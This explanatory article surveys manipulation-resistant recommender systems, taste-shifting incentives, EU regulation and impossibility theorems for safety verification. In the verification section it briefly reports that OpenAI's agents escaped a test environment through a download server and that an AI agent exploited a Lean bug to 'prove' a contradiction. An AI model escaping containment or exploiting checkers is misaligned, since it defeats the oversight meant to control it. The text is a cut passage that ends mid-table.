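The guarantee depends on honest voters whose taste matches Alice's. Let D be the smallest number of such voters who between them have voted for a share f of the good items. Let p be the smallest share of good items in any round, and W the largest number of honest voters on any item. Then

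expected number of bad recommendations ≤ (1 + 2p)/(p·f) · D · log₂(4(W + M))

with the logarithm rounded up. It appears because a helpful voter may start with as little as c/2 divided by W + M, and needs about that many doublings to reach the threshold alone.

Suppose that p and f are both 0.5, D is 5 and W is 1,000. With up to a million fake votes per item, Alice gets at most 880 bad recommendations, no matter how long she uses the system. With up to 10 billion, the limit is 1,440, which is about a fifth of the stories she would read in a year at 20 a day. Yu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this D · log M growth by more than a constant factor.

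DSybil's results on a year of data from Digg were somewhat better. About 12% of recommendations were bad when each story had 10 billion fake votes and an average of 1,239 honest ones. That fell to 4% if Alice had used the system for a month before the attack began. D was small on Digg because a few very active people vote on a large share of the good stories. The guarantee would be much weaker for a user with unusual tastes, or on a site where everyone votes rarely. DSybil also doesn't handle five-star ratings.

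This doesn't contradict Resnick and Sami's result, because M is still finite and the loss still grows with its logarithm. To limit M, Yu and colleagues suggest requiring each account that votes on a heavily contested item to solve a one-minute computational puzzle every week. An attacker would then need about a million computers to cast 10 billion votes on one item.

### A guarantee for every honest group

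The influence limiter and DSybil both learn whom to trust from one user's repeated experience with the same raters. But on a large site, two people may rarely rate the same things. Christiano (2014) proves a guarantee for this harder setting in *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*.

The model has N users and T rounds. In each round, two users meet and each decides whether to interact. If either refuses, both get a payoff of 0. If both agree, each receives a payoff between −ρ and ρ and learns only their own. The model also covers recommendations by treating a video as a "user" that always agrees and gets 0. The viewer's payoff is positive if the video was better than what they would have done instead.

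Now take any set H of honest users, meaning users who follow Christiano's protocol. In the recommendation setting, H also includes the videos that these users like on average. Let OPT(H) be the total payoff they would have received by always interacting with each other and never with anyone else. Christiano's theorem is that

expected payoff of H ≥ OPT(H) − O(ρ · (N·T²)^(1/3))

where O(…) hides a constant factor. The subtracted term is the regret, the shortfall against a benchmark that requires knowing from the start whom to trust. The theorem needs one of three conditions: users can pay each other, one side of every interaction always gets 0 (as with videos), or any two honest users expect equal payoffs from meeting.

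The protocol does not need H as an input, and its guarantee holds for every possible H simultaneously. For example, horror fans and parents of small children can both be honest groups, and each does nearly as well as if it had found the videos that suit it in advance. The guarantee holds even if the dishonest users coordinate and form a large majority.

The protocol works by storing, for each pair of users a and b, a probability P_ab that they should interact. All of these start at 1. After each round, a learning algorithm chooses how strongly to "join" or "cut" each pair:

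new P_ab = P_ab − C_ab · P_ab + J_ab · (1 − P_ab)

Here C_ab and J_ab are the strengths of the cut and the join. If an honest group had done much worse than OPT(H), then one fixed adjustment, joining all pairs inside the group and cutting its links to outsiders, would have greatly increased its payoff. But the learning algorithm guarantees that no fixed adjustment would have done much better than the ones it made, so the group can't have done much worse than OPT(H). This argument only works if the probabilities change slowly, which is why the regret grows as T^(2/3).

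Christiano also proves that every protocol has a regret of order ρ · (NT)^(1/2) in some cases. If a coin toss sets every payoff to +1 or −1, no protocol can expect to gain anything. But some group of users will turn out to have been lucky in its meetings with each other. Each user has about T/N meetings and so a typical surplus of about √(T/N), which adds up to about √(NT) over all users. Since the benchmark is chosen with hindsight, every protocol falls short of it by that much.

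### How long the guarantee takes to become useful

Christiano's example is a community where people do each other favours. In each round, a randomly chosen user can give up 1 unit of utility to help another, who gains 1 + ε on average. The actual benefit is either ρ or 0, so a recipient who gets nothing can't tell whether the favour failed by chance or the other person never did it.

Let α be the share of honest users and k = T/N the number of rounds per user. If honest users always helped each other and nobody else, each would gain αεk on average. The theorem guarantees

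average payoff ≥ αεk − O(ρ · k^(2/3) / α)

Take ρ = 2 and ε = 0.5, so that a favour costs 1 and brings a benefit of 2 three times out of four. The theorem doesn't give the hidden constant, so assume that it is 1. The guaranteed payoff is then positive only if k is greater than (ρ/(α²ε))³. If the regret could be reduced to the order of the lower bound, which Christiano thinks is probably possible, the exponent would be 2 instead of 3:

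| Honest users | Rounds per user before the guarantee is positive | With regret of the order of the lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 4,096 | 256 |
| A tenth | 64 million | 160,000 |

Each round involves two people, so if half of the users are honest, each user must take part in about 8,200 rounds before the guaranteed payoff rises above zero. At 20 rounds a day, this takes more than a year. If only a tenth are honest, it takes about 17,500 years at the same rate. Guaranteeing half of the ideal payoff takes eight times as long in either case. These are worst-case figures, and the protocol might do much better against real attackers, though the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

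The theorem also requires verifiable identities, and its guarantee is weak if accounts are free. Each extra dishonest user can raise the total regret by about ρ · k^(2/3), which in the first row of the table is 512 times the cost of a favour. An attacker can also invent interactions between fake accounts to increase T. Christiano acknowledges that the bounds are too loose to discourage an attacker from creating many accounts. One proposed remedy is to require a deposit from new users and return it if their interactions go well.

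The protocol can advise someone whether to watch a proposed video, but not which of a hundred videos is best. It also needs a large central computation, and honest users can gain in the short run by reporting lower payoffs than they received. A classic theorem in economics implies that no protocol with this guarantee can remove that incentive in every case.

### Capping each account's effect

A simpler approach is to limit how much any account can change any score. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) calls a voting method L-Lipschitz resilient if removing one voter changes each item's score by at most L. F malicious voters can therefore move a score by at most F · L, even if no honest person has rated the item.

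The average and the median both fail this test. If a video has only one rating, that rating determines both of them completely. Allouah and colleagues propose a modified median, the value z that minimises

z²/(2L) + |z − θ₁| + |z − θ₂| + …

where θ₁, θ₂, … are the voters' scores. Without the first term, the result would be the ordinary median. The first term pulls the score towards 0, and each vote pulls it towards the voter's opinion with the same limited force, however extreme the opinion is. With L = 0.1, five honest votes of −1 give a score of −0.5. If three fake accounts then each vote a million, the score rises to −0.2, exactly three times L.

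Tournesol, an open-source platform for recommending YouTube videos, uses a version of this method. Contributors compare videos in pairs, and the software turns each person's comparisons into scores and combines them. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2024) describes the system, which by then had more than 10,000 active users and 190,000 comparisons of 35,000 videos. Each video appeared in only about 11 comparisons on average, so a few fake accounts could outnumber the honest contributors who compared it.

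Tournesol converts the combined score m to a displayed score of 100m/√(1 + m²) and recommends only videos that reach 20. It sets L to 0.1, so two contributors can bring m to at most 0.2, which gives a displayed score of 19.6. Three can bring m to 0.3, which gives 28.7, so the cap no longer keeps the video below 20.

This makes it important to check who the contributors are. Tournesol trusts accounts with email addresses from domains where it is hard to get many, such as the World Health Organization's. Trusted users can vouch for others. A theorem shows that one user can create at most four times their own trust in this way, however many accounts they vouch for.

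Untrusted accounts also count, but their combined weight on a video can be at most 2 plus a tenth of the trusted contributors' weight, where a fully trusted account has a weight of 1. Throwaway accounts alone, however many there are, can therefore raise a video that nobody else has rated to at most 19.6, just below the threshold. But an attacker who also has one trusted address needs only two throwaway accounts to raise that limit to 28.7.

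A smaller L would make such attacks harder, but it would also keep good videos from scoring as high. Even at L = 0.1, a video needs at least six fully trusted contributors to reach a displayed score of 50. Hoang and colleagues considered L = 0.05 but feared that only videos with very many contributors would then get a noteworthy score.

### Voting among many recommenders

These methods all replace the recommender's usual way of combining ratings. *PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) instead adds a guarantee to any existing recommender. It trains many copies of the recommender, each on the ratings of a small random sample of users. Each copy votes for the items it would recommend to a given user, and the items with the most votes form the final list.

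A few fake accounts can't affect most of these copies, but larger numbers can. In a data set of 6,040 users, adding 10 fake accounts leaves 42% of the 500-user samples with no fake account. Adding 50 leaves only 1.4%.

Each user's certificate guarantees that at least r of the N recommended items stay on the list if an attacker adds up to e fake accounts, whatever ratings they enter. To compute r, the method compares how many votes each item has with how many the fake accounts could add or remove. Jia and colleagues obtain a larger r than earlier methods because they account for each copy of the recommender having a fixed number of votes, so an attacker who wants to push several items off the list has to split the affected copies' votes among several replacements.

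They tested PORE on MovieLens, a standard collection of film ratings. To measure accuracy without an attack, they hid a quarter of each user's ratings and counted how many of the ten recommended films were among the hidden ones:

| Data set | Recommender | One model | PORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 943 users | Item-based | 33.1% | 33.3% |
| 943 users | Bayesian Personalized Ranking | 35.0% | 35.2% |
| 6,040 users | Item-based | 27.0% | 26.3% |
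| 6,040 users | Bayesian Personalized Ranking | 32.4% | 36.3% |

The guarantee therefore causes little or no loss of accuracy in normal use. It requires a lot of computation, though, since Jia and colleagues trained 100,000 copies by default to get tight certificates. The certified accuracy falls as the number of fake accounts grows, and can reach zero when they make up a large share of users. Still, on a data set of 10 million ratings, PORE gave useful certificates, while a method adapted from image classifiers certified nothing against even one fake account.

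The calculation starts from ratings that contain no fake accounts, which a real platform can't be sure it has. The certificate covers attacks that aim to spoil the list as a whole. If it guarantees nine of ten recommendations, an attacker can still take the tenth, which is enough to promote a single video. Jia and colleagues leave to future work a guarantee against promotion, which would limit the number of real users who see the promoted item.

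An attacker can promote an item with very few fake accounts. *IndirectAD* (2025) describes an attack that links the target item to another item and uses that item to reach the intended users. The attack increased the target's exposure when fake profiles made up as little as 0.05% of users, or 500 in a million. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025) presents an attack that generates realistic fake profiles with only partial knowledge of the ratings and no knowledge of the recommender's internal workings. *IndirectAD* reports tests on public data sets, so the attack's success rate could be quite different on a live platform with its own fraud detection.

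Language models can also help defend against fake accounts. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes LoRec, which uses a language model to estimate how likely each user is to be fake and gives suspicious users less weight in training. This may stop many current attacks, but it gives no bound on the damage from an attacker who learns what the language model flags as suspicious.

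### Limiting the number of accounts

Every bound here gets worse as the number of fake accounts grows, so a platform also needs a way to limit that number. Yu and colleagues review the options. Checking passports or credit cards works but drives users away. Attackers can get around phone verification by using cheap numbers, and around CAPTCHAs by having visitors to their own websites solve them.

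Another approach uses the social network and assumes that fake accounts have few real friends. At best, such methods limit the number of accepted fake accounts to roughly the number of links between honest and malicious users. Suppose everyone has ten contacts and an attacker takes over 0.1% of the honest accounts. The attacker then has about as many links as 1% of the number of users, and could get roughly that many fake accounts accepted. An item may receive no more honest votes than that, so the fake accounts could still match them.

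Identity checks can't stop real people from coordinating. Hoang and colleagues cite a 2023 report that organised groups had infiltrated Community Notes, the system on X (formerly Twitter) in which users write and rate corrections to posts. A cap such as Tournesol's still limits what each member can do, and the influence limiter reduces the influence of those whose ratings mislead others. But both treat a coordinated campaign like people who sincerely agree. Christiano's theorem even protects such a group if its members follow the protocol, because it guarantees every group good results by that group's own standards.

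## Can a guarantee limit how a recommender influences its users?

A recommender that resists fake accounts can still change what its honest users want, even if its designers never intended it to. If the system earns a reward for each click, training can favour recommendations that shift users towards tastes that produce more clicks. A guarantee against this has to specify which changes in a person are harmful, which is much harder to write down than a limit on how far fake ratings can move a score.

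### Why changing a taste can pay

Suppose a user clicks on a cooking video with probability 0.5 and on an angry political video with probability 0.3. Seeing one political video gives the user a taste for them, and the probability for later ones rises to 0.9. The recommender shows two videos in a row:

| Videos shown | Expected clicks, first video | Expected clicks, second video | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
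| Cooking, then cooking | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Political, then political | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

A system that maximises the next click shows cooking both times. One that maximises clicks over both steps shows politics, because politics brings 0.2 fewer clicks than cooking at the first step but 0.4 more at the second. Over ten steps, politics brings 8.4 clicks and cooking brings 5.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) explains that recommenders trained with reinforcement learning, which maximises total reward over a series of actions, have an incentive to shift users' tastes. Short-sighted systems can also shift tastes, though without planning to. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) adds that engineers who keep retraining and tuning a short-sighted system may end up selecting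 the versions that raise long-term profit, which could bring the incentive back.

Clicks are also a poor measure of what people want. Petrova (2026) reports in *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* on research that found X's feed favours posts at odds with users' stated values, possibly because users reply to posts they dislike.

### Predictions that change the data

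In ordinary distribution shift, the data change for reasons outside the model. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study the case where the model itself causes the change. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters θ. Its performative risk is its average loss on those data:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], for z drawn from D(θ)

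A model is stable if no other model would do better on the data it produces, so retraining returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a unique stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the most that the data can move (in Wasserstein distance) per unit of change in θ. The loss must curve upwards in θ by at least γ, and β limits how fast its slope changes as θ or the data change. If ε is half of γ/β, each round of retraining at least halves the distance to the stable model. If ε is γ/β or more, retraining may never settle. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that online algorithms whose average regret shrinks to zero reach stability however the data respond, so they do not need ε to be below γ/β.

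A stable model can still have changed its users. In an example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues, two equally large groups start with a 70% and a 30% probability of liking a certain kind of video. Each prediction pushes a group's true probability further from 50% than its starting value, by a fifth of the prediction's distance from 50%. The first model predicts 70% for the first group, which raises the true probability to 74%. The retrained model predicts 74%, which raises it to 74.8%, and repeated retraining settles at 75%. The predictions are then exactly right, but the group's probability of liking the videos has risen by five percentage points.

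Minimising performative risk makes this worse. The model that minimises it predicts 83% for the keener group and pushes the true figure to 77%. Exaggerating lowers the average squared error from 0.1875 to 0.1833 because it strengthens people's tastes, and people with stronger tastes are easier to predict.

Perdomo and colleagues also prove that the stable and the optimal parameters are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. A platform could try to estimate ε by deploying different models, but the resulting bound would cover only the model's parameters and accuracy. The theory has no baseline for users' tastes, so it treats every distribution a model produces as equally acceptable.

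### Penalising changes in taste

Carroll and colleagues (2022) do choose a baseline. They train a model on past recommendations and clicks to predict how users' tastes would develop under a new recommender. They then train the new recommender to maximise the sum of three scores for the items users choose: the items' value under users' current tastes, under their initial tastes, and under the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations.

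They tested this on simulated users, whose true tastes they knew. They designed the simulation so that changing tastes would pay:

| Recommender | Value by current tastes | Value by initial tastes | Value by tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with the added scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The unpenalised long-term system got the most engagement from items that were worthless by the users' original standards. The added scores fixed this but reduced the system's engagement by 30%.

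The method penalizes changes in a user's tastes but doesn't limit them. In the cooking example, the three scores add up to 3.0 for two cooking videos and 2.7 for two political ones. Over three steps, however, politics scores higher, at 4.65 to 4.5. This is partly because random recommendations, which serve as the baseline, would also have given the user a taste for politics, so the method doesn't penalize some of the change.

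A regulator could turn the penalty into a limit on the gap between the scores, but checking it would require knowing people's tastes. Carroll and colleagues' learned model ranked the recommenders correctly, but it estimated the unpenalised long-term system's score, judged by users' initial tastes, at 1.28 when the true score was −0.08. Nobody could measure that error on a real platform, because tastes can't be observed directly. The method also assumes a known rule for how tastes lead to choices.

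### Removing the incentive

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, change what the system gets credit for. They call tastes a "delicate" part of the environment, meaning that it is hard to say which tastes are good and easy to do damage by influencing them deliberately. Let Z(a) be the tastes that follow from action a, and let ā be a default action. An ordinary system maximises the expected value of U(a, Z(a)), where U is the total reward. Theirs maximises

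E[U(a, Z(ā))]

so it evaluates each action as if tastes developed the way they would have under the default. If the default leaves tastes alone, two political videos count as 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 clicks, and cooking wins over any number of steps.

The proof uses a causal diagram, with arrows from the system's actions to whatever they affect. The system has an incentive to control users' tastes only if some path leads from its actions through those tastes to its reward. The new objective removes that path. An auditor with access to the training code could check that the path is gone, if the diagram is right.

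However, a system can change a user's tastes without an incentive to do so. If the user had started with a 0.6 chance of clicking on political videos, the system would show those videos immediately because they are the best match, and the chance would still rise to 0.9. Farquhar and colleagues saw such drift in a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article. Their objective slowed the drift with little loss of accuracy but did not stop it, and even random recommendations caused some drift.

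Safety therefore depends on tastes being "stable", so that unintended influence does little harm. Farquhar and colleagues call proving stability an open challenge. Designers choose the default, and beyond a single time step they also have to rely on a simulator or further assumptions, because experiments alone can't identify the effects that the objective requires.

### What counts as manipulation?

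Carroll and colleagues found in 2023 that definitions of manipulation by AI systems draw on four elements, each of which is hard to test:

| Element | Meaning | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Influencing the user increases the system's reward in training | The system may never act on it |
| Intent | The system behaves as if it had planned the influence to serve its objective | There is no agreed test, and proposed ones need access to the system's internal model of the world |
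| Covertness | The user is unaware of how the system is trying to change them | Users may misjudge this, and asking them can prompt a "yes" |
| Harm | The user would have been better off without the influence | Someone has to decide what "without" means and what "better off" is |

All recommendation influences people, often for their benefit. A news feed should change what its readers believe, and a program that chooses maths exercises is useless if its students learn nothing. A guarantee that defined all deliberate influence as manipulation would prohibit both.

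One reply is to rely on consent. Carroll and colleagues suggest that influence is persuasion if people know about it and agree to it, coercion if they know and don't agree, and manipulation if they don't know. Another is to ask users what they want, such as how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and to ask later whether they approve of how they have changed. A platform could then promise that 95% of users stay within their own limits, which is easy to check. Approval after the fact is weaker evidence, since a system that changes people's tastes may also change what they approve of.

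The objection does rule out a useful limit on influence in general. A limit has to name a particular effect and an alternative to compare it with, and the size of the effect depends heavily on the alternative. For example, *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, estimates that replacing the current recommender would reduce viewing by 16% if the replacement were random, 12% if it showed everyone the most popular titles, and 4% if it used an older personalised method.

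Users also disagree about whether a chronological feed is preferable. In the US, 46% prefer chronological feeds and 26% prefer algorithmic ones, but the heaviest users prefer algorithmic feeds by 44% to 38%, according to YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*. A company shouldn't choose the baseline against which its own influence is measured. If it compared each release only with the previous one, 50 releases that each shifted an attitude by 0.02 standard deviations could add up to a shift of a full standard deviation.

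### What field experiments have measured

Randomised experiments can measure a recommender's influence without a model of users' tastes. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025), 1,256 X users installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds for a week. Moving hostile political posts down the feed made people 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale (95% interval 0.2 to 4.1), and adding such posts made them 2.5 degrees colder. Anger and sadness changed by about 4 to 5 points out of 100 while people were using the feed, but not detectably in the survey afterwards.

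For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid X users to keep to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 completed the study. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved an index of political attitudes by 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction (95% interval 0.04 to 0.21). The switch had no detectable effect on party loyalty or hostility between parties.

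Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this to people continuing to follow the accounts the algorithm led them to, though the two groups had used different feeds to begin with and may differ in other ways. If they are right, this is a problem for performative prediction, which assumes that a model produces the same data regardless of which models came before it.

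In the largest of these experiments, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or one of five alternatives on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months. The alternatives, which promoted constructive posts or added news, reduced an index of hostility between parties by 0.027 standard deviations on average. Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and rose by 0.32 on X. People also rated their experience slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations, so improving one outcome can worsen another.

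Experiments like these can support a statistical guarantee. Gauthier and colleagues' interval implies, at 97.5% confidence, that assigning such users to the algorithm moved the index by at most 0.21 standard deviations on average. But an average shift of 0.12 could mean that everyone moved by 0.12, or that 6% of people moved by 2 and the rest not at all, which would be far more worrying. An experiment cannot observe the same person under both feeds at once, so it cannot measure each person's shift directly. The bound also no longer applies once the algorithm changes.

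Such experiments also miss how ranking changes what people post. In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026) considers this effect neglected. If a feed rewards angry posts, people will write more of them, and users in the control group will see those too.

Measuring an effect to within 0.02 standard deviations takes about 19,200 people in each of two groups, if researchers don't adjust for participants' earlier answers. A large platform could easily run a study that large, but independent researchers face severe constraints on platform experiments. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) proposes using open networks such as Bluesky, where outsiders can supply the ranking algorithm. Results from those networks may not carry over to TikTok.

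### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the systemic risks of their recommenders (Article 34) and to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them (Article 35). The Act sets no numerical limit on influence. On 6 November 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had neither adequately assessed nor adequately addressed the risks of "rabbit holes", in which the feed keeps showing similar videos, such as ones about sadness or body image. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, expects consequences for other platforms with similar feeds.

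The European Commission had already objected to TikTok's addictive design in February. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that the fine could be up to 6% of the parent company's worldwide turnover, and that TikTok called the findings "categorically false".

The AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if these materially distort people's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The distortion can be the system's objective or its effect. The person must also have lost much of their ability to make an informed decision, and made a decision they would not otherwise have made.

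An auditor would struggle to test whether a recommender changed a particular person's decision, because an experiment can show that a feed changed the average decision in a group, but not whose decisions it changed. The word "purposefully" in the EU AI Act adds another difficulty. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) proposes interpreting it in terms of incentive, intent and covertness. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) acknowledges that incentive and intention are difficult to prove, and considers foreseeable harm as a substitute.

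Compliance with the Digital Services Act is easier to audit because an auditor can check whether a platform assessed a risk and whether its countermeasure works. The Act also requires very large platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling. That feed would be a natural baseline for a randomised comparison, and the company couldn't choose a different baseline to suit itself.

A regulator could address rabbit holes by limiting what the feed shows instead of how people change. For example, a rule could require that no more than 3 of any 20 consecutive videos be about dieting. Ordinary code can enforce this for every user, and an auditor can confirm it from the logs. The guarantee would depend on the accuracy of the classifier that labels the videos, since any dieting video it missed would not count towards the limit. The regulator would still need evidence about how the videos affect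 people to decide whether 3 in 20 is low enough.

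## Which guarantees are impossible, and under what assumptions?

Ordinary code can ensure that a feed shows at most 3 dieting videos in any 20, but mathematicians have proved that no method can provide certain broader guarantees. Each proof depends on assumptions, and a useful guarantee may still be possible for a system that doesn't meet them. For example, no detector that must always give an answer can be guaranteed accurate under arbitrary new conditions, but one that may abstain can avoid errors under those conditions.

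### No procedure can judge every program

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose a program H could. Someone could then write a program that runs H on its own code and does the opposite, running forever if H's answer is that it will stop and stopping otherwise. H's answer for that program would be wrong, so H cannot exist.

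Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, apply this to safety. Let Viol(P, x, s) mean that program P, after s steps on input x, has done something forbidden. Anyone can check a single case by running the program. P is safe if

for all x and all s, Viol(P, x, s) is false.

The claim that a program is safe is a Π₁ statement, meaning that it is true if a checkable condition holds in every one of infinitely many cases. No procedure can correctly sort all programs into safe and unsafe. Given an unsafe program Q and any program M, we can build a program that simulates M and then behaves like Q. This program is unsafe exactly when M stops, so a procedure that sorted all programs correctly would also solve Turing's halting problem. The proof assumes that an unsafe program exists and that simulating M first neither causes a violation nor prevents Q's.

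Kang and Kim prove that any automatic tester that always stops after a limited number of tests will pass infinitely many unsafe programs, even if an AI model trained on every known exploit chooses the tests.

The theorem requires unlimited memory, so strictly it doesn't apply to any real computer. A pedestrian detector's network, for example, performs a fixed number of steps on a finite set of possible images, so a complete verifier can settle any such question about it, given enough time. But a machine with n bits of memory has up to 2ⁿ states, and n is in the billions, so nobody can check them all.

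The theorem doesn't prevent anyone from proving one particular program safe. The usual method is to find an invariant, a property that holds at the start, survives every step and rules out a violation. For example, a feed might show a dieting video only if the previous 19 videos include at most two dieting videos. The invariant is that the last 20 videos include at most three. It holds at the start and no step can break it, so it holds however long the feed runs. Some safe programs have no such proof, but designers don't have to use them. Kang and Kim recommend building a system so that its safety can be proved before deployment.

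Even then, relying on the proof requires four things:

- The proof checker must accept only valid proofs. In 2026, the developers of Lean, a widely used proof checker, fixed several bugs that AI systems had found, one of which had let an AI agent "prove" a contradiction.
- The mathematical theory behind the proof must be consistent. If it "proved" an unsafe program safe, it could also prove the violation by calculating it, and so would contradict itself. By a theorem of Gödel's, no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency.
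- The specification must express what people mean by safe.
- The mathematical model must match the deployed system. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment through a server for downloading software, which they could also use to send requests elsewhere. A valid proof about a model without that second function would not have stopped them.

A second proof checker can catch errors in the first, but people have to judge the specification and the match with reality.

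### Are complex cases impossible to certify?

In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) looks for a limit in individual decisions instead of whole programs. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits.

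Let P(x) mean that the decision recorded in x complies with a policy. Hasan's theorem says that any sound formal theory has a limit beyond which it cannot prove any statement of the form

P(x) and K(x) > n.

Suppose a formal system could prove, for some very large n, that a particular string x has Kolmogorov complexity greater than n. A short program could then search through all possible proofs until it found one of such a statement, and print x. That program needs only a fixed number of bits plus about log n bits to store n, so the complexity of x would be less than n, which contradicts the statement.

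This theorem is valid, and is essentially one that Gregory Chaitin proved in 1974. But Hasan concludes that no verifier can certify all compliant cases above some complexity, which doesn't follow. The theory cannot prove that x is complex, but it may still be able to prove that x complies. Suppose the policy is that a car may never exceed 50 km/h, and x is a log of a million speed readings. Even if the readings are as random as coin tosses, which makes x very complex, a simple program can check that none of them exceeds 50.

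If a computation can check the policy, every compliant case has a proof. If no computation can, the difficulty is undecidability, which Turing discovered, and complexity doesn't add to it. Hasan recommends attaching a proof to each decision. That can be a good design, because checking a proof is usually easier than finding one, but it wouldn't help if no proof existed.

### Learning from people who disagree

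*On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2022) argues that a large model trained on varied data from unverified users cannot be both accurate and secure, where "secure" means that it resists malicious users and doesn't reveal any one person's data.

They start with averages. Suppose N people each submit a vector, a list of d numbers, with a length of at most Δ. Of these people, f are malicious, and nobody knows which. Then no method can guarantee an error smaller than

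f · Δ / (N − f)

when it estimates the average of the honest people's vectors.

For example, suppose 100 people rate a video, ten of them maliciously, and it receives 90 one-star ratings and 10 five-star ratings. If the malicious raters gave the five-star ratings, the honest average is 1. If they gave ten of the one-star ratings, the honest average is 1.44. The data are the same in both cases, so any method gives the same answer in both, and that answer is wrong by at least 0.22 stars in one of the cases. The formula also gives 0.22 with Δ = 2, because ratings lie within 2 stars of the midpoint of the scale.

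The privacy limit concerns differential privacy. This standard requires that removing one person's data change the probability of any result by at most a small factor (apart from a small allowance). For any method that meets it, some inputs lead to an average squared error of at least

C · d · Δ² / (N² · (log 2d)⁴)

where C is larger for stricter privacy. The idea is that a method has to blur its answer to hide one person's contribution, and with more numbers to publish it has to add more blur in total.

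El-Mhamdi and colleagues get from averages to large models in four steps:

1. Training repeatedly averages the parameter changes that different people's data call for.
2. In the simplest learning problem, the best model is the average of people's vectors. A method that could learn everything securely could therefore also estimate averages securely.
3. Malicious users who control only their own data can do as much damage as ones who submit arbitrary vectors. The proof of this covers linear and logistic regression, under certain conditions, but not neural networks.
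4. Large models have a huge number of parameters and learn from people who disagree, so d and Δ are both large.

The theorems hold, but they don't fully support the conclusion. Step 2 rules out a method that is secure for every learning problem, but a secure method may still exist for a particular problem. The numerical limits are also less severe than they look. For a model with a trillion parameters and one malicious user in a thousand, El-Mhamdi and colleagues calculate that the squared error cannot be brought below a million. This means an error of at least 1,000, which is only 0.1% of Δ, since they take Δ to be about a million. With a billion users, the privacy formula also gives about 0.1% if we ignore C and the logarithm, and including the logarithm makes the limit even weaker.

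An error of 0.1% could still matter. If people's vectors mostly cancel out, their average may be shorter than the error, and an attacker can choose the error's direction to do the most harm. But two networks with slightly different parameters can behave the same way, so an error in the parameters does not necessarily change the network's behaviour.

The assumptions suggest several ways out:

- **Curated data.** El-Mhamdi and colleagues doubt that there is enough. They estimate that all books contain about 10¹³ words, many of them unreliable, while a billion internet users write 10¹⁵ words in a decade. A specialised model may need far less.
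- **Verified contributors.** Checking that each account belongs to a different person reduces f, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues themselves recommend it.
- **Data on which honest people agree.** If a majority is honest and everyone supplies enough data from the same distribution, secure learning is possible.

A carmaker can meet these conditions fairly well for a pedestrian detector. It owns the cameras, chooses the labelers, and can expect them to agree about most images. A recommender has to rely on its users' ratings and learn how those users disagree. It can learn whom each user should trust instead of using a single average, as the influence limiter does, but that method has its own lower bound.

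### Judging updates by their scores

A model's own training updates can make it unsafe, even without an attacker. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) considers a system that keeps proposing changes to its parameters and a gate that accepts or rejects each one. Let δₙ be the probability that the gate accepts an unsafe change at step n, and tₙ the probability that it accepts a safe one. Ideally, the sum of all δₙ would be finite, to limit the total risk, and the sum of all tₙ infinite, so that improvement never stops.

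Scrivens proves that a gate cannot achieve both if it judges changes by features that overlap for safe and unsafe ones, such as test scores, and δₙ shrinks at least as fast as c/nᵖ for some p > 1. The proof uses a standard inequality,

tₙ ≤ C · δₙ^β

where C and β < 1 depend on the overlap. To accept very few unsafe changes, the gate has to demand scores that safe changes rarely reach either. For δₙ = 1/n² and β = 0.75, tₙ is at most C/n^1.5, which has a finite sum. The overlap has to be strong enough to allow a β above 1/p. The theorem also leaves a gap, because some sequences δₙ have a finite sum but shrink more slowly than it requires.

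The limit is also severe over a finite number of steps. Suppose each step offers one safe and one unsafe change, and the gate may accept one unsafe change in total, on average. If the scores of both kinds follow normal distributions with the same spread, the most safe changes it can accept depends on how many standard deviations separate their means:

| Steps | Safe changes accepted, means 1 apart | Safe changes accepted, means 4 apart |
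|---|---|---|
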